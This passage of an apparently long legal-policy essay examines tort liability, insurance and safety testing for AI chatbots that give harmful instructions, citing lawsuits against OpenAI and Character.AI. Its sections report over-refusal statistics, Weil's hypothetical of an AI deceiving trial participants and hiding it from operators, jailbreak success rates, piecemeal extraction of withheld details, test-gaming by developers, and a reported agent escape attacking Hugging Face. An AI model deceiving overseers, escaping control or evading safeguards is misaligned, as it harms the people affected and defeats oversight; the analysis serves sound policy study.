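The case for strict liability is stronger when the developer can pay. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that negligence only pushes companies to adopt well-established safety practices, whereas strict liability also rewards them for discovering new ones. This matters because nobody knows how to make a model refuse reliably. Ramakrishnan replies that strict liability ignores a model's benefits to people other than its developer. A company that pays for every misuse but earns little from a chemistry teacher's question has a reason to refuse to answer it.

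Weil's answer is to subsidise the benefits directly. That might work for medical research, but a government seems unlikely to pay OpenAI for each legitimate question about drug interactions. The problem is much smaller for questions about making weapons of mass destruction.

### Dosing advice, attacks and mass-casualty weapons

This kind of deterrence works best against bad dosing advice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safeguard costing $5 million a year would prevent ten serious injuries a year, with damages averaging $2 million each. If 30% of victims would sue and win, the safeguard saves the developer $6 million a year, which covers its cost, but at 20% it saves only $4 million. A modest change in how many families sue could therefore decide whether the developer buys it.

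For drug-making, q is probably close to zero, for the reasons given earlier. If 1% of the harm led to a successful claim, damages would have to be about 100 times the harm, and if nobody sued, no multiplier would be large enough. Penalties that a state can seek without an injured buyer are more promising.

Attacks on other people fall in between. Injured victims and bereaved families are very likely to sue, and police who search the attacker's phone may well find the conversations with the AI. The disputes over duty, causation and speech lower q, and a law that protected certified developers from liability for users' misuse, as Ball proposes, would lower it further.

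Another problem is that many attackers would carry on after a refusal. Suppose a $5 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $300 million attack from 20% to 16%. Society's expected losses fall by $12 million a year. If victims win 20% of the time, the developer saves only $2.4 million of that under strict liability. Under negligence it may save nothing, because the safeguard would have stopped only one attack in five. Victims could still win with good evidence that their attacker depended on the chatbot.

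After a mass-casualty attack with a biological or chemical weapon, there would be many plaintiffs, and investigators would work very hard to trace the attacker's sources. The limit here is A. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) adds that judges sometimes restrict liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" liability is unfair or bad for society.

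Tracing is also harder with an open-weight model, because the developer usually has no record of what people ask it. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards the riskier kind of release, since victims will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used. He thinks negligence partly corrects the problem, because a jury could find the decision to release the model careless. But victims would still have to show first that the attacker used that model.

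### Weil's proposal to punish near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes making developers pay for that risk before one happens. When a smaller accident reveals the risk, they would pay its victims punitive damages based on how much worse the accident could have been.

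His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its operators. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages total $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

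The same idea could apply to harmful instructions. Suppose a chatbot helps a man try to make a biological weapon, and he is so inept that he injures only a neighbour. The neighbour's medical bills might be small, but a court using Weil's method would also consider how likely the same help was to cause an epidemic. If police arrested the man before he hurt anybody, there would normally be no injured plaintiff to bring the claim.

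Weil admits that existing law is an obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the compensation. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. He replies that some precedents support high ratios, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. But legislatures can't remove a constitutional limit, so developers could delay or reduce these payments for years even if a state adopted his plan.

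In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that courts could estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened. He expects their estimates to be inconsistent, and he thinks developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of making their models safer. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, since a regulator has to guess earlier and with less evidence. But it doesn't resolve the worry about inconsistency, because a regulator makes one estimate for everybody. Two juries could put the same risk at 0.2% and 0.002%, which would make one award a hundred times larger than the other.

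The amounts in Weil's example may also be too low for his purpose. The developer pays the $2 billion only if a smaller accident happens first and its victims win. If one deployment in ten led to such an accident and victims won 30% of the time, the developer would expect to pay $60 million for a $2 billion risk. For the expected payment to match the risk, the award would have to be about $67 billion, which would bankrupt most companies. Weil concedes that his approach works badly if smaller accidents that reveal the risk are unlikely.

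Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. A company could block the clumsy requests that beginners make while its model remained just as useful to a trained biologist. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledged this danger. He said the formula should put heavy weight on how closely the small harm is linked to the catastrophic risk, so that developers gain most from measures that reduce both. This is the right principle, but it gives the jury another quantity to estimate, and the experts on each side would probably give very different estimates.

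Under Trout's plan, a developer would pay the government a fee each time it trained a powerful model, before any harm occurred, and the government would cover the losses from a disaster. The fee would depend on a survey of experts about the risks. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. This makes honesty the best strategy for each expert who believes that most of the others are honest. Developers would also take the survey. Because they have a reason to understate the danger, Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee.

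A fee paid in advance doesn't depend on victims suing, and a company can afford it more easily than the full cost of a disaster. But Trout's sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Unless the survey also covered safeguards, a developer that greatly improved its refusals would pay the same fee as one that did nothing.

### What compulsory insurance would fix

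Weil also wants legislatures to require liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough money to cover itself would not be allowed to release the model.

Companies facing very large risks tend to buy too little insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have to pay himself. Compulsory insurance removes this choice and makes the company pay for the whole risk through its premium. In Ramakrishnan's example, if a developer had $200 billion of cover and victims always won, the advanced safety programme would cut a fairly priced premium by $1 billion, so the developer would gladly pay the extra $40 million for it.

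However, insurance doesn't correct for victims who don't sue or can't win. An insurer pays only successful claims, so in the first example, with q at 0.3, the safeguard would reduce the fair premium by only $18 million, and the developer still wouldn't buy the safeguard. Punitive damages could make up for the missing claims, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't let companies insure against them. A legislature that wanted both parts of Weil's plan would have to decide who pays when a punitive award exceeds the developer's assets.

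Requiring each company to hold a minimum amount of money is a cruder alternative. Shavell objects that this would exclude some firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. His example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only $100,000. An article in Lawfare proposes instead that the leading AI companies share any liability that one of them can't pay, which would give each a financial reason to care about the others' safeguards.

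### The nuclear precedent

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of a nuclear accident into three layers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The paper credits this system with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market, and it recommends a similar one for AI catastrophes.

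In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) also proposes copying much of it. He would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes up to a cap and require them to insure against that liability. He argues that a cap far above what a company owns would still be an improvement, because bankruptcy currently limits what the company can pay.

Weil thinks nuclear liability rules are the wrong model for AI. He argues that limiting a nuclear operator's liability does little harm because regulators know how to make a plant safe, but that nobody can write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe. So he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. His objection is strongest for the government's layer of coverage, because a developer has no financial reason to prevent losses that taxpayers will cover. But no company could pay for the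 worst outcomes, so removing that layer would mostly leave victims uncompensated.

The government could restore some of the incentive by charging for its promise, but it did this badly in the nuclear industry. Trout notes that each plant's fee was its maximum power output multiplied by a fixed amount, so running the plant more carefully did not lower the fee.

### Whether insurers would reward safer models

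Insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from policies sold to companies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering them optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. An exclusion doesn't reduce what a developer owes, and a developer that pays its own claims keeps the full benefit of preventing them, but an insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to study it.

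*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) judges risks by six criteria, including whether losses occur at random, whether insurer and customer can agree on a premium, and whether the largest possible loss is limited. Bad dosing advice does fairly well on these criteria, because the individual losses are moderate and insurers could eventually collect enough claims to estimate them. But one faulty update could change the answers that millions of people receive on the same day, so an insurer might face thousands of claims at once. A biological attack does very badly, because there are no past claims to learn from and no obvious limit to the loss.

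Whether insurance makes AI models safer depends mainly on what insurers can observe. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance leads companies to take the right level of care if insurers can see how careful each company is and set its premium accordingly. If insurers can't, companies take no care, because the insurer covers all the harm and careful companies pay the same premium as careless ones. Compulsory full insurance could then be worse than no insurance, which at least leaves the company's own money at risk.

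Trout is optimistic about insurers that cover catastrophes. Because they have few past claims to rely on, he expects them to study the causes of accidents and inspect their customers, as nuclear insurers do. They would also probably have to pool their money, which would stop a lax insurer from taking customers from a strict one. He also cites the nuclear industry's own safety body, which one of the industry's insurers requires its members to join. That body once warned a company's board and the regulator about problems the company had ignored, which got the chief executive dismissed. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more doubtful, noting that some scholars think people overstate insurers' ability to monitor and influence their customers.

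Insurers could monitor refusals fairly cheaply. They could send the same dangerous requests to every developer's model, much as NBC News did when it compared OpenAI's models, and charge developers more if their models comply. A developer might train its model to pass the insurer's test and little else, so the insurer would have to keep changing the questions. Insurers would find it harder to tell whether a developer's employees take warnings about dangerous users seriously. Shavell makes a similar point about a nuclear plant, where an insurer can easily check that a safety device is there but may not know how well the operators are trained. For example, an insurer could have confirmed that OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, without discovering that it would miss the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account.

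## What safety tests measure and how they count in court

An insurer that wants to charge careful developers less needs a way to tell whether one model gives fewer harmful instructions than another. A jury needs the same comparison to decide whether a developer could have done better. Testers try to measure this by sending models a set of requests and grading the replies, but the score depends heavily on which requests they send and what they count as a failure.

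### Four measures

The harmful-answer rate on direct requests is the easiest to measure. Testers ask for dangerous help in plain words and count how often the model provides it. They can also measure the harmful-answer rate under deliberate attack, when they disguise their requests or otherwise try to defeat the safeguards. This rate is usually much higher. Over-refusal is the share of legitimate requests that the model declines. XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, measures it with safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of these questions outright.

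Testers can also grade whether a harmful answer is accurate, specific and complete enough to help anyone. The 2024 StrongREJECT benchmark paper found that some attacks that got past a model's safeguards also made its answers worse.

An update can improve a model on one measure and make it worse on others, as in this invented example:

| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 5% | 1% |
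| Harmful answers under deliberate attack | 40% | 55% |
| Refusals of legitimate requests | 2% | 6% |
| Average quality of harmful answers (0 to 10) | 3 | 7 |

Suppose users send both the old and new versions of an AI model 10,000 direct requests for dangerous help and 1,000 deliberate attacks. The old version gives 900 harmful answers and the new one gives 650, so the developer could truthfully announce an improvement. But the average quality of those answers rises from 3 to 7. Multiplying the number of answers by their average quality gives 2,700 for the old version and 4,550 for the new one, so a competent criminal would prefer the new version. The new version would also refuse 60,000 of every million legitimate requests, up from 20,000.

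Tests with small samples can also miss failures. GPT-5 refused all 20 of NBC News's requests, but a model that complied with 13% of such requests would still have about a 6% chance of refusing 20 in a row. A developer with hundreds of millions of users needs to know about failures much rarer than that.

These measures also suit some kinds of harmful instruction better than others. Testers and developers can usually agree that a model should refuse to help make a nerve agent. But someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs a correct answer, so a model that never refuses could be giving either excellent or deadly advice. Tests of medical advice therefore have to measure accuracy, and doctors have to write the questions and grade the answers.

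### What recent tests found

In 2025 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark called FORTRESS. It contains 500 expert-written adversarial requests about weapons, terrorism and other crimes, along with a set of harmless counterparts. It scores each model from 0 to 100 on the danger of its answers and on over-refusal, meaning refusal of the harmless requests. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 78 for danger and almost zero for over-refusal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 and 1.4. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest danger score of the group, 14, but the highest over-refusal score, 21.8.

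Safety doesn't always require much over-refusal, although these three results suggest it does. OpenAI's o1 scored 22 for danger, not much worse than Claude, and only 5.2 for over-refusal.

Testing one model with and without a safeguard shows the safeguard's effect more clearly than comparing two companies' models, which differ in many ways. Anthropic ran such a test in early 2025. Its researchers sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet 10,000 computer-generated attacks seeking help with weapons of mass destruction, and 86% succeeded. With filters screening both the requests and the answers, 4.4% succeeded. The filters raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by about 24%.

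Anthropic published a better version in January 2026 that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours, but no attack produced answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is a demanding test, though a system would pass it even if an attacker got good answers to seven of the eight questions.

Government testers have also found large differences between models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common attack, against 8% for the American models tested for comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that the expert time needed to get help with biological weapons had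 risen from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Needing seven hours of expert work would probably stop most of the people a developer worries about.

Tests of medical advice have found worse results. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) cites a study of ChatGPT Health, the medical product OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers tested it on 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, producing 960 answers. According to the complaint, the product failed to recognise more than half of the high-risk emergencies, and its crisis alerts became less reliable as the danger increased. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't mean that half of its medical advice is wrong.

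Most of the models in these tests are several generations old, but the results still show that developers can greatly reduce the help their models give with weapons of mass destruction if they are willing to pay for it. The evidence on drugs and ordinary weapons is thinner. Anthropic's filters targeted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Hunters, nurses and parents routinely ask about guns and drugs, so equally strict filters on those subjects would block far more legitimate questions.

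### Partial answers instead of refusals

Until 2025 OpenAI mostly trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why this works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. A model can often answer a biology question safely in general terms, but enough practical detail could help someone do harm. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. The user might be preparing for a holiday display, doing school research or building explosives.

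With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a new training method based on judging the answer instead of the user. It rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the limits of OpenAI's safety policy, so the model may explain a principle but leave out the practical details. OpenAI compared a version of GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. It reported that the new model was considerably more helpful and also safer, especially on questions with both good and bad uses, and that its remaining failures were less severe. The two models differ in other ways, but OpenAI says it got the same result in controlled experiments.

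If that is right, the number of refusals is now a poor measure of safety, because a model trained this way may refuse less often while giving away less dangerous detail. Graders have to read each answer and judge how much it would help someone cause harm, and they will disagree about that more often than about whether the model refused.

A user could also get around this method by asking for the missing details one at a time. Single-question tests would miss this because each answer might look acceptable by itself. In court, a partial answer could be harder to defend than a refusal. Suppose the chatbot had given Cole, the attacker in the earlier example, a general explanation of the weapon he used on Ruth. The developer would argue that a library book contains as much, while Ruth's lawyers would argue that the developer had chosen how much the chatbot would tell him and had allowed too much.

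### Tests as evidence of a safer design

Anthropic's experiment with filters is close to ideal evidence for a plaintiff who must show that a safer design was practical. It compares the same model with and without the safeguard, and measures how much computing the safeguard needs and how much usefulness the model loses. Courts weigh these quantities under the risk-utility test for design defects. A developer sued over a chemical weapon would have trouble claiming that nobody knew how to build such a filter, but one sued over advice on guns could fairly reply that the experiment covered a different subject.

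Maya, who followed a chatbot's bad advice on combining medicines, could use a test more directly. Chatbots give varying answers to the same question, so her expert could run her conversation 100 times with an extra safeguard and 100 times without it. If the safeguard prevented the dangerous answer 90 times, that would be good evidence it would have protected her. This experiment would help Ruth less, because it could show that the chatbot would have refused Cole but not that he would have given up.

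Such experiments require the original model. Anyone can rerun an open-weight model, but OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o, the model at issue in many current lawsuits. Plaintiffs' experts would need a court to order OpenAI to keep the model and let them test it.

Several plaintiffs instead cite safeguards that OpenAI already had. Scott Winters, the pastor who blames ChatGPT for his embolism, points out that it refuses to reproduce song lyrics or explain how to make poison. His lawyers infer that OpenAI could have made it stop conversations like his. The comparison with lyrics is weak, because recognising a famous song is much easier than recognising a medical emergency from a patient's description. The comparison with poison could be more useful to James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. OpenAI would struggle to argue that ChatGPT could not have refused such requests.

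Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, warn companies that their own measurements can become evidence against them. In one hypothetical case, a company leaves its safety features off by default because its measurements show that people use the product less when they notice the features. Engineers would regard that as a sensible trade-off. But after a vulnerable user is harmed, the plaintiff's lawyer can tell jurors, "They didn't have to design it this way," and show them the measurements.

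Whether a jury hears about a safer design can also depend on when it was introduced. Under the federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove carelessness or a defect, although they can use it to prove feasibility if the company disputes that. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, four months after the Florida State University shooting, so OpenAI could try to keep GPT-5's better results out of the federal suits over that attack. California's Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims, so the families in the coordinated California cases may be able to show jurors how much GPT-5 improved.

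### Tests and the standard of care

In a negligence case, plaintiffs can also use test results to show what careful companies do. If most developers' models refuse a request and one developer's model usually answers it, a jury may well conclude that that developer was careless. The comparison helps plaintiffs less when every company performs badly, but a court can still find negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugs had not given them working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm. Few other owners had supplied them either, but Learned Hand held that an entire industry can lag behind reasonable care.

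Testing is part of reasonable care. Madison Askins, a bystander wounded in the Florida State shooting, is suing OpenAI. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) lists thorough red teaming and independent safety audits among the precautions that could have reduced or prevented her injuries. OpenAI tested its models before the shooting, so she will have to show that it tested them too little.

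The most detailed version of this accusation is in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT. They allege that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google event by one day, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. They rely largely on press reports and statements by former employees. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a similar claim.

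A short test can be adequate, and plaintiffs would have to prove that a longer one would have found the problem. The Raine family has some evidence on this point because OpenAI later ran a harder test.

### Evaluations that plaintiffs use against OpenAI

According to the Raine complaint, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (a developer's public report on a model's abilities and risks) contained two very different scores for the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to every request for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but it scored 73.5% in a test that used longer conversations. The family argues that OpenAI built the model for long conversations but tested it almost entirely on isolated questions.

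This is a strong criticism of the original test, but the harder test also used more challenging material, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI published the lower score four months after Adam's death, and that score doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew about the weakness when he was using the chatbot.

OpenAI's monitoring gives the family better evidence of the company's knowledge. They say its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation. According to the complaint, OpenAI advertised up to 99.8% accuracy for its self-harm detector, but the detector gave the last photograph he sent a risk score of zero. A detector can score very well on a benchmark and still miss the case that matters most, and even its correct flags protect users only if the developer acts on them.

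At least three complaints from 2026 also use OpenAI's own evaluations or safety standards, though less precisely. Sam Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT's personalised drug advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics", Bloomberg Law reports. A company's internal standard doesn't define reasonable care, but jurors tend to think badly of a company that breaks its own rules. Using those rules against developers could encourage them to write less demanding ones.

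Winters's lawyers cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o as proof that the company knew about the danger. In the card, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to do more research on the model's effects in health and medicine. That statement shows the company had thought about medical risks, but it is much weaker evidence than a test result showing that the model told sick people to stay at home.

Askins cites OpenAI's admission in May 2025 that it had released an update to GPT-4o although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released that update on April 25, eight days after she was shot, so it could not have contributed to the shooting. She also quotes OpenAI's later statement that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time", so the important question for discovery is when it learned it.

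Other plaintiffs rely on what companies have said about risk in general. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX quote executives' predictions of catastrophe. They also quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the worst accident. These statements show that the companies take the danger seriously, but not that a particular model gave dangerous answers. Executives could respond by talking less about risk in public. Anthropic can do this less in documents for investors, because securities law requires companies to disclose important risks.

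### The reward for not looking

Every test that reveals a problem may later help a plaintiff. Henderson and colleagues quote OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which reported that an early version of the model readily answered questions about killing people and making a dangerous chemical. OpenAI found those answers through its own testing and, before release, trained the model to stop giving them. If that training had failed, the system card would have helped a plaintiff prove that the company knew about the problem.

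This is why Henderson and colleagues worry that claims requiring proof of knowledge or recklessness will encourage developers to build obscure systems and keep "blinders on".

A hypothetical example shows how the liability rule affects a developer's incentive to test. Suppose a test costs $1 million and the model has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that the test would find. Fixing the flaw costs $10 million, and leaving it in place would injure people whose claims are worth $30 million. If the developer is liable only for dangers it knew about, skipping the test costs it nothing, while testing and fixing any flaw costs an average of $6 million, so a selfish developer skips the test. If it is also liable for dangers that a reasonable test would have found, skipping the test costs an average of $15 million, so it tests the model and fixes any flaw.

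The law already limits how much a developer can gain by staying ignorant. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The leading case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), in which a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. A court could similarly treat an AI developer as knowing about a danger if it cancelled a test because early results looked bad. The doctrine probably wouldn't cover a developer that never thought of the test, since the Supreme Court said wilful blindness requires more than recklessness or negligence.

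Henderson and colleagues note that the problem would shrink further if courts accepted general knowledge that models sometimes produce harmful text, because every developer now has that knowledge. But courts in comparable copyright cases have usually required knowledge of specific violations.

Ordinary negligence is a better answer for most of the current lawsuits. Courts consider what a reasonable company would have known, so ignorance is no defence if a careful developer would have run the test. California's rule on product warnings similarly covers dangers that were "known or knowable" when the company sold the product. Askins therefore alleges both actual notice and constructive notice, which means the law treats a company as knowing what it should have found out. A developer facing claims like these gains little by avoiding tests, and it loses its best evidence that it was careful.

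The incentive not to test, which worries Henderson and colleagues, is therefore strongest in claims for aiding and abetting, in requests for punitive damages, and in any case where a judge decides that the First Amendment requires proof of knowledge. It is weaker in negligence claims but doesn't disappear, because a plaintiff must show what the missing test would have found, which is harder than presenting the results of a real one. Some developers may still prefer to risk skipping the test.

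Compulsory testing would remove a developer's choice about whether to test. Henderson and colleagues suggest that regulators could certify a developer's safeguards before release. Winters's lawyers want pre-release tests like those for medical devices. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helps represent the Nelson family, wants OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT Health until rigorous testing and independent oversight show that it is safe. A testing requirement works only if it specifies the test well. GPT-4o's perfect score on single questions would have satisfied a regulator who required only single-question tests.

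The law could also protect companies that test in good faith. Henderson and colleagues propose this for false statements, arguing that trying to remove them should not increase a developer's liability. They also suggest a safe harbour for companies that follow best practices. For harmful instructions, the protection would need limits. In the example above, a developer that was free of liability once it had run the test would spend $1 million on testing and leave the flaw in place. A better rule would stop plaintiffs from using the decision to test as evidence of fault, but let them sue over a serious problem that the developer found and ignored. Many US states have a similar rule for hospitals, which keeps doctors' reviews of their colleagues' mistakes out of court but lets patients sue over the mistakes.

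Testing can also create liability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The state accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards during experiments and failing to monitor what happened. Testers often need a model without its usual safeguards to learn what it can do, so a broad ruling against OpenAI could make some research more expensive. Such a ruling should have little effect on tests for harmful instructions, because the model only has to write text for a grader and needs no internet access.

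## What AI companies changed after being sued

Families began suing Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024 and OpenAI in August 2025. Both companies have since changed their chatbots many times. Some changes make a chatbot less likely to give harmful instructions, but most do something else, such as keeping teenagers out of certain conversations or alerting a parent. Almost all of the changes have at least one plausible cause besides the lawsuits.

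| Date | Change | What had just happened | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI limits sexual conversations with minors | Megan Garcia sued the same day | Restricts content for minors |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a more cautious model for teenagers | Two Texas families sued days earlier | Changes answers, for minors only |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Adam Raine's parents sued a month earlier | Restricts content for minors, alerts parents |
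| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Regulators had asked questions, and more families had sued | Removes users |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages | Several more families had sued | Applies the teenage limits to more accounts |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Several plaintiffs had blamed that model | Removes a permissive model |
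| February 2026 | OpenAI promises Canada better police referrals and detection of banned users | The Tumbler Ridge shooting, but no suit over it yet | Reports and excludes users |
| April 2026 | OpenAI keeps an alleged stalker's account locked | A judge ordered it | Excludes one user |
| May 2026 | OpenAI describes updates that help ChatGPT notice danger building up over time | Tumbler Ridge families had sued in the US two weeks earlier | Changes answers |

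### Character.AI

Character.AI's early changes followed its lawsuits very closely. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced its limits on sexual conversations on the day Garcia sued over her son's suicide. Such limits take more than a day to build, so the work must have begun earlier, perhaps because of the boy's death eight months before. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reports that the same update improved detection of conversations about self-harm. The company promised more changes within a month. Dupré, a journalist at Futurism, connects those with revelations about characters on the app with suicide and paedophilia themes.

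The Texas families' suit was more closely related to harmful instructions because it alleged, among other things, that the app had given instructions for self-harm, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). Days later, the company announced a separate model for teenagers, which a spokesperson called "more conservative", as CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users* reports. A different model gives different answers, but the company stressed romantic content, and adults kept their own model. The company also said that users often caused bad responses by trying to get them.

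In October 2025 Character.AI announced it would end open-ended conversations for everyone under 18. It would lose about 10% of its 20 million users as a result, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company attributed the decision to news reports and to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. The Federal Trade Commission was then examining how seven companies' chatbots affect children, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025).

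The lawsuits may still have mattered. A company being sued has good reason not to credit the lawsuit for a safety improvement, because that can sound like an admission. Five months earlier, a judge had refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, which made an award of damages more likely.

If the company can identify minors, the ban keeps them from receiving any instructions in these conversations, including how to hurt themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about how the company would verify ages. The ban changes nothing for adults. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several plaintiffs, called the ban a "good first step" but told Fortune that it left in place the features that make users of all ages emotionally dependent.

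### OpenAI after the Raine suit

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about its safeguards (Belanger, 2025, *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage*). In that post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. The rule that ChatGPT allegedly broke was therefore more than two years old. After the suit, OpenAI promised to make its models follow that rule more reliably, especially in long conversations.

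A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which spend longer thinking before they answer. In its tests, these models followed safety rules more consistently. The change could well reduce harmful instructions, but OpenAI's example of a sensitive conversation was one with a user in acute distress, and someone asking how to make a weapon may show no distress.

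The parental controls have less to do with harmful instructions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), linking a teenager's account to a parent's reduces the teenager's exposure to graphic content, violent role play and viral challenges, and lets the parent set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. If human reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option added later for adults, who can choose a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert. These alerts might save lives, but they don't change the chatbot's answers.

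OpenAI's rules for how its models should treat teenagers are more relevant. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists "dangerous activities and substances" among the subjects that call for extra care. To apply such rules, OpenAI has to know which users are teenagers. Three weeks after the Raine suit, it announced a plan to estimate users' ages in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), and it began using the system widely in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the system considers signals such as an account's age and when its owner is active. Adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age with a selfie.

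Protections for minors would not have covered most of the people in the cases about harmful instructions. Sam Nelson was 19 when he died, and Bowen Wan was a working engineer. The Tumbler Ridge shooter may be an exception, because she had told ChatGPT she was a minor, according to the judge's order quoted by CP24.

Estimating users' ages also makes it easier to relax the rules for adults. OpenAI (2026) said in January that it was working to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses", and on a version of ChatGPT that gives adults more freedom. Many of those refusals were probably worth removing, but a company worried mainly about damages would be more likely to keep them.

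OpenAI made that promise while announcing the retirement of GPT-4o, the model that many plaintiffs blame and that Anthropic's testers had found permissive about drugs and weapons. Removing it from ChatGPT probably reduced harmful instructions, but it is hard to credit the lawsuits for the removal. OpenAI had first withdrawn GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it after some paying users complained. It then kept the model for more than five months after the Raines sued. OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

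Outside programmers can still use GPT-4o in their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A plaintiff's expert may therefore be able to test some version of it without a court order, though not necessarily the version a particular user talked to.

### Police referrals and changes to ChatGPT's answers

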